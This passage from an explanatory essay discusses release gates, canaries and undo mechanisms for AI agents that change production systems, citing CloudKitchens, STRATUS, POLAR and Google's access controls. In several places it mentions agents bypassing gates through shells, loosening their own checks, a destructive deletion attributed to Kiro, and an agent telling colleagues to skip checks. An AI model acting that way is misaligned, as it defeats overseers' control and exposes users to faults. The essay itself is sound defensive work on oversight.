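At first, the system used only the Mann–Whitney test. CloudKitchens later added Fisher's exact test for proportions, such as the share of requests that fail, because it works better on small samples. Suppose the canary and the baseline each handle 100 requests, and six fail, all on the canary. If the versions were equally reliable, all six failures would land on the canary only about 1.4% of the time. However, a system that can roll back whenever a check fails tests the data repeatedly, which Lindon and colleagues found can cause many false alarms. Dauginis and Chen don't mention a correction for this.

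### What CloudKitchens improved, and the results

Over several months, CloudKitchens fixed several weaknesses. One was that the canary's share of traffic depended on the number of instances. A service with two instances gained one canary and one baseline, making four in total, so a quarter of its traffic went to the new version. CloudKitchens now sets the canary's share in the software that distributes requests, so even a small service can start by sending little of its traffic to the new version.

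Comparing the canary with the baseline could also miss some faults. If a release accidentally deletes a function that other programs call, the canary produces no metrics for that function. After an incompatible change to a data format, the canary can have fewer errors than the baseline, because only the new version can read the new format. The system therefore also tracks important operations from start to finish across several services.

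The company also had too many needless rollbacks, because any failed check triggered one. It now uses three levels of check. A "critical" failure causes an immediate rollback, a "warn" failure alerts the responsible engineer, and a "debug" failure is only logged, so engineers can see whether the check is reliable.

More than 80% of service releases now use a canary, and among services that fulfill orders, the share is more than 95%. (Later in the same post, Dauginis and Chen put the overall share at nearly three-quarters.) In the third quarter of 2025, the system blocked more than 1,100 bad releases, about 12 a day. The improvements helped it catch 82% more bad releases than in the second quarter, while canary releases rose by 28%. The number of bad releases caught per canary release therefore rose by about 42% (1.82 / 1.28 = 1.42).

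These are the company's own before-and-after figures, with no control group. If developers wrote more faulty code in the third quarter, the system would have caught more of it even without the improvements. A language model labels most blocked releases as sound or bad, and people label a random sample. The company tracks false alarms but doesn't publish the rate. Even if half of the blocked releases were sound, the gate would have stopped about six bad ones a day. The figures don't separate AI-written releases from the rest, so we can't tell whether the gate works equally well on both.

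### How STRATUS limits and undoes a repair

A canary is less useful when an agent is running commands to repair a system that is already failing. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for this work, in which separate agents detect, diagnose and repair failures on a Kubernetes cluster. The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access, and only one agent at a time can make changes.

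The repair agent works in transactions, which are groups of commands that the system either keeps or undoes as a whole:

1. Record the state of the system and the severity of its problems.
2. Run up to 20 commands.
3. Measure the severity again.
4. Keep the changes if severity is no higher than before. Otherwise, undo all of them.

The severity measure is

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service targets + w₃ × unhealthy machines

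where the weights are positive numbers. If the whole system is unavailable, severity is infinite. With every weight set to 1, a system with six alerts, four broken targets and five unhealthy machines has a severity of 15. In one of Chen and colleagues' illustrations, an agent installs a bad version and severity climbs from 15 to 24 and then 30, so STRATUS undoes the repair and returns to 15. In another, moving work off a machine raises severity from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9, and STRATUS keeps the result. Judging only the end of the transaction allows for repairs that have to make things worse for a moment.

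But users still experience the 30 while it lasts. The rule limits lasting damage but not exposure, since one command in a transaction could change all 40 servers. It also relies on a final reading taken when the commands finish, so a change that causes a slow memory leak could pass. Undo works best alongside a canary and an observation window.

STRATUS saves the earlier state of whatever each command changes so that it can undo the changes, starting with the latest. It replaces some destructive actions with reversible ones, for example by moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it, and it rejects actions that it can't undo. The agent can't delete a namespace, which is a named group that can hold all the parts of an application. This rule would stop a deletion similar to the one that the Financial Times attributed to Kiro. STRATUS also blocks interactive shells and commands chained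 together, because checking every possible combination is impractical.

### Benchmark results for STRATUS

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS with GPT-4o on simulated failures from two benchmarks. The table shows the share it repaired.

| Version | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Retries without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| One attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |
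| Best other agent tested | 46.2% | 9.2% |

Undo made a large difference on AIOpsLab. Without it, each new attempt started from whatever mess the last one had left. But STRATUS took more than three and a half times as long as the best other agent.

On ITBench, undo made no difference to the success rate. In eight of the problems, restarting the failed parts of the application cleared the alert, although this might not work on a real fault. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) note in *SREGym* that a simple loop of restarts can "solve" these problems without fixing the defect. A release gate that relies mainly on alerts has a similar weakness, because a change that silences an alert looks the same as one that fixes the problem.

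Clark and colleagues tested newer models on SREGym, a set of 90 problems that includes 34 from AIOpsLab and ITBench. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, STRATUS repaired 78.5% of the failures, the highest rate of any agent, which they attribute to undoing and retrying. Claude Code, running on the same model, repaired 75.6%. When Clark and colleagues added short, unrelated disturbances, STRATUS fell to 61.1% while Claude Code stayed at 76.3%. A disturbance during the final reading could make a good repair look harmful and cause STRATUS to undo it. Clark and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, a control group would help.

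### Actions that undo can't reverse

The guarantee in STRATUS depends on every undo restoring the earlier state exactly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard when a change affects an application's own data or anything outside the system. An agent can restore a server's settings, but it can't recall an email or take back a wrong bill that a customer has already read. Liu and colleagues point out that rollback also fails if an outage wipes data or cuts operators off from the system they need to repair.

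Some actions can only be partly undone. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) gives the example of an agent that triggers a deployment through another company's service. Other programs may use the new version before anyone finds a conflict. The agent then needs a compensating action, such as redeploying the old version, but this doesn't undo what happened in the meantime.

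A gate can check whether an action is reversible before the agent takes it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores reversibility from 0 to 1. An exact reversal can score up to 1, a refund with a cancellation fee scores less, and an effect outside the system scores 0. POLAR blocks an action if any step in its reversal scores below 0.80. In simulated customer service, the gate raised the average task score in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and type of work, and stronger models often did worse with it. Blocking everything irreversible probably prevents too much useful work.

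Staging can still help with irreversible actions if the agent can divide them. An agent that has to email a million customers can send the first 100 messages and check for mistakes before it sends more. If an irreversible action can't be divided, the gate should require a person's approval.

### Changes that don't pass through the gate

A gate checks only the changes that pass through it. CloudKitchens' percentages cover service releases, so they don't measure how often people change settings, databases or servers directly. Cloudflare had a careful gate for software in 2025, but changes made through other channels caused both of its large outages that year. An agent with access to a shell or cloud console can also bypass a gate, so it is still worth training agents to stage changes themselves.

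Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes and stages 98% of them by habit. That leaves 20 unstaged. Now suppose the company adds a gate that stages every change passing through it and covers 90% of changes. If the habit fails equally often inside and outside the gate, the number left unstaged is

1,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 2

With the gate alone, up to 100 changes would go unstaged, so in this invented example the habit contributes more than the gate. But nobody has shown that an agent can stage 98% of its changes, whereas a company can check what its gate covers.

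The estimate of 2 also depends on the failures being independent, which is doubtful. The same urgent request might lead an agent both to leave the pipeline and to skip the canary. There may also be no convenient way to stage direct changes. And if the pipeline did the staging in most of the agent's training examples, the agent may have had little practice staging changes in a shell. In the table, the total stays at 20 lapses in 1,000 changes and only their location varies.

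| Lapses among the 900 changes inside the gate | Lapses among the 100 outside | Changes left unstaged |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 20 | 20 |

In the last row, the gate adds nothing because it covers only changes the agent would have staged anyway. The gate can also create some of the dependence. A slow gate gives an agent trying to finish its task a reason to look for a way around it.

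Closing the routes that bypass the gate is more reliable than assuming that the gate and the agent's habit of staging changes fail independently. If the gate covered 99% of changes, at most 10 in 1,000 could go out unstaged, even if the habit failed every time outside the gate. Google removed most employees' shell access to production machines (Google, 2024). It built narrow tools for predictable tasks. For the rest, employees send commands through a "safe proxy", a program that checks each command against rules and can require another person's approval. A coding agent could have a similar tool for changing timeouts, which would accept a change to one server first and refuse changes to the other 39 until the observation window had ended with healthy readings.

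These controls don't have to slow down everything the agent does. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes letting an agent read code and run tests freely but escalating any attempt to start a deployment. Few changes should then bypass the gate. If there were 100, the company could review every one to see whether the agent's habit of rolling out in stages fails more often in those changes.

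### Who can halt a rollout or override the gate

Halting a rollout should be easier than continuing it, because a needless halt usually causes some delay, while wrongly continuing can expose every user to a fault. The gate, the agent and any engineer on duty should each be able to halt the rollout without asking.

Overriding a halt should require approval from someone who didn't request the change. Google grants access to its sensitive services only with a second authorized person's approval and a reason tied to an ongoing emergency. Temporary access usually lasts less than a day. Amazon's peer review for production access follows the same principle.

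CloudKitchens gives its engineers more freedom. They decide what to do about "warn" failures and can adjust the checks on their own services. Dauginis and Chen say this increased trust in the system and led more teams to use it. The engineers also probably know best which metrics are unreliable. But this freedom lets the person who wants a release loosen the gate blocking it. An agent shouldn't have that power, especially if its training rewarded finishing tasks. It could propose a new threshold, but a person should approve it, and the change should apply only from the next release.

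The approver should see the canary's readings directly from the monitoring system, because the agent's summary may leave out a problem. In Swerdlow's anecdote, an agent told its user's colleagues that they could skip the checks, and an approver with only the agent's account could not judge such a claim. A second agent on the same model is a poor substitute for a person, since it may accept the same bad reason for skipping a check.

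Returning to a version that worked an hour ago shouldn't need anyone's approval, as long as the data is still compatible with it. The company also needs a way to reach production if the gate breaks. Google lets someone open a shell on a production machine alone only when staff would otherwise be locked out. It keeps the keys for this offline, on tamper-resistant hardware, and logs the full session. A coding agent should never have access to such keys.
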